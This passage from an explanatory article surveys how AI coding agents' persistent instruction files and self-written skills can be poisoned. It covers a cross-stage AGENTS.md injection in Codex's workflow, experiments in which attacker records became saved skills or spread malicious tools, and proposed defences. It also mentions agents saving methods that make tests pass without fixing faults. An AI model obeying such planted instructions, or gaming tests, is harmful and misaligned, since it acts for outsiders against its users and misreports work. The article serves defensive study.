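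In unattended runs, Gemini CLI now loads a folder's configuration only if the folder has been explicitly declared trusted. Existing jobs that relied on automatic trust stopped loading their project settings, and Google warned that others might fail silently until their owners changed the list of permitted tools. Google's packaged workflow for GitHub normally uses the latest version of Gemini CLI, but projects that had pinned an older version had to upgrade it themselves.

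The owner declares trust by setting an environment variable. The owner can set it right away if a job handles only trusted colleagues' work, but Google tells owners to follow its security guidance first if the job handles strangers' work. Because the variable is the same in both cases, Gemini CLI can't use it to check whether the owner secured the job.

### A file that one Codex run left for the next

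Novee found a different problem in an automated workflow that ran the agent in several stages in OpenAI's Codex repository. Underhill reports that an attacker's instructions could persist between stages through a writable AGENTS.md. One run could write the file, and a later run would load it as instructions.

Folder trust would not have helped, because the folder belonged to OpenAI. The agent had in effect turned a stranger's text into project instructions. Without a record of how the text had got there, the agent had no reason in the later run to treat the file as the stranger's work.

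OpenAI responded by separating the stages in its own workflow and documenting AGENTS.md as untrusted input. The researchers warned that other organisations with similar workflows might still be vulnerable.

Google changed its product's default, so even careful users had to repair jobs that stopped working. OpenAI's response avoided that disruption, but anyone building a multi-stage workflow has to know about the risk and design around it.

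### Skills that an agent writes for itself

Some agents save instructions so they don't have to work out the same procedure again. Jiang and colleagues list OpenClaw among them. Its library combines skills the agent generates with skills other people publish. The agent can use existing skills to generate new ones, and it runs skills through a shell or as code.

Their comparison lists verification by the user as the check on results, and the ClawHub registry and VirusTotal's scanning as governance. The registry and scanning suit skills that people publish or download. A skill that the agent writes and keeps on the same computer need not pass through the registry, so the user may be its only reviewer.

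Even without an attacker, there are reasons to trust a skill the agent wrote less than one the user wrote. Self-written skills slightly lowered agents' success rate in the benchmark cited by Jiang and colleagues, who attribute this to wrong or overly specific lessons. An agent may also save a method that works only because of a quirk in its environment, such as a way to make tests pass without fixing the underlying fault. If it builds new skills on that method, the mistake can spread through the library.

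### How sessions turn into instructions

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, tested what happens when an attacker supplies some of the experience from which a system writes its skills. Their main test used SkillClaw, which pools sessions from many users. Let T_t be the records available in round t, and S_t the skill library at that point. A filter F selects records, and a model E uses them to write an update:

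S_{t+1} = S_t ⊕ E(F(T_t), S_t)

The symbol ⊕ means that the system applies the update to the library. The attacker could contribute records to T_t but could not edit the library or see the model's prompt. SkillClaw's checks mainly test whether a lesson is useful, not whether its source is trustworthy.

When three of the 30 records in a batch came from an attacker, the new skill contained the target instruction in 546 of 600 trials (91.0%). The rate ranged from 70% with GPT-5.4 to 100% with two other models. In a separate test with one model, one attacker record succeeded in 5 of 25 trials, two in 21, and three in all 25. The system is meant to ignore isolated accidents and learn from repeated experience, so an attacker can exploit it by supplying several records.

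The rate was lower, at 61.5%, on Trace2Skill, a system that analyses each record separately before combining the lessons. Chen and colleagues used harmless stand-ins and examined only the text of the resulting skills, so the figures do not measure how often an agent would carry out the instructions. They also switched off SkillClaw's optional quality checks, which might have stopped some of the attacks.

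They conclude that "authentic provenance is not trustworthy provenance." The log would correctly show that the organisation's own agent wrote the skill, even though the idea came from an outsider.

### Skills that outlast their source

Deleting the attacker's text may not undo the damage. *SkillJack* (2026) tested two other systems that turn records into skills, using 150 records. Of the attacks that worked through skills, 80.0% persisted after the researchers deleted the original records. On one system, a safety check flagged 98.5% of the poisoned records but only 11.4% of the skills made from them. Scanning the finished skill may be too late, because the rewriting removes much of the evidence.

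In *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the skills are programs rather than folders of instructions. The researchers placed malicious programs in a shared library and gave coding agents 153 software tasks. Even without running a planted program, an agent could read it as an example while writing its own tool and copy the harmful code into that tool.

Across six models, the agents added a new malicious tool on 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks. By the end, the libraries contained 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious tools as the researchers had planted. With three of the models, the malicious tools continued to spread after the researchers removed the originals, because the agents kept finding and copying their own versions. Blocking the original publisher or its tool names would not have stopped these copies.

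All three experiments used research systems, mostly with shared libraries or pooled records. None measured how often Claude Code, Codex or OpenClaw would save a harmful lesson from one person's ordinary sessions. But Ning and colleagues' tests, in which a skill changed its own files and caused harm in a later session, included Claude Code. The general risk of delayed harm therefore extends beyond experimental harnesses.

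### Proposed limits and their costs

The simplest proposal is to stop the agent from changing its own instructions. Codex's sandbox already keeps its settings folder read-only, but AGENTS.md is normally outside that folder. Extending the protection to instruction files and skills would stop a misled agent from writing instructions for the next session to follow. The user would then have to save useful lessons by hand. Metere's rule is less strict because it allows approved edits that pass verification before the next session.

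For automated workflows, Underhill recommends isolating the stages and treating files that a workflow generates as untrusted until something validates them. This addresses the Codex problem, since a later run would not load whatever an earlier run left behind. It also makes more work for whoever builds the workflow, because the stages need another way to pass on their results.

Chen and colleagues propose more detailed authorship records. For each change to a skill, the system would keep the exact edit, the version of the program that wrote it, the sessions that supported or contradicted it, and the groups of users those sessions came from. Maintainers could then trace a suspicious rule back to its source. But the records would include parts of people's sessions, which may contain private material.

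They also tried using the records to decide what to save. Their test rule required support from at least three users and three groups of similar records. It blocked all 25 attacks they tried and accepted the one legitimate change. One legitimate change is too few to estimate how much useful learning the rule would block, and an attacker with several accounts might get past it. The rule also wouldn't work for a skill library on one developer's laptop, where every session comes from the same user.

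Reviewing new skills before reuse suits a single user better. Wu and colleagues propose a quarantine in which the agent can save new tools, but later tasks cannot find them until a curator signs them. They describe the spread of malicious tools using two rates: how often an agent copies a malicious tool it has retrieved, and how often later tasks retrieve the copy. Reducing either rate to zero stops the spread. Quarantine targets the second rate and does not depend on the model recognising an attack, but it cannot prevent harm during the task in which the agent writes the tool.

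Requiring review means the agent learns only as fast as somebody can review its work. This could remove most of the convenience of an agent that writes a tool on every task. The loss may be smaller for skills, since self-written skills may not help much.

Wu and colleagues also tested a simpler defence, a standing warning in the system prompt against the kind of copying their attack relied on. It reduced the rate to 6.7% or less in every test without significantly reducing task completion, but agents also copied legitimate helper code less often, by up to 11.7 percentage points. As with other prompt warnings, its effect depends on the model, so Wu and colleagues recommend also using the quarantine where someone is available to review.

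### When the release-notes skill changes

Suppose the agent reads the stranger's invitation and then adds a step to the release-notes skill. If the harness trusts everything in the user's folder, the next session will load that step as the developer's own instruction. If the agent adds the step to CLAUDE.md instead, the stranger's text could also influence the permission classifier that checks the agent's actions, because Anthropic gives the classifier the project's standing instructions.

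An authorship record would show that the agent made the change in a tainted session. The harness could keep using the developer's last version and show only the added lines for approval.

A change with no record is harder to handle. The harness could detect it by comparing the file's hash with that of the approved version, but the developer may have edited the skill in another program, or something else may have changed it. Treating every such change as the developer's would again mean trusting the skill because of its location. Asking for approval after every change can lead people who often edit their skills to approve out of habit.
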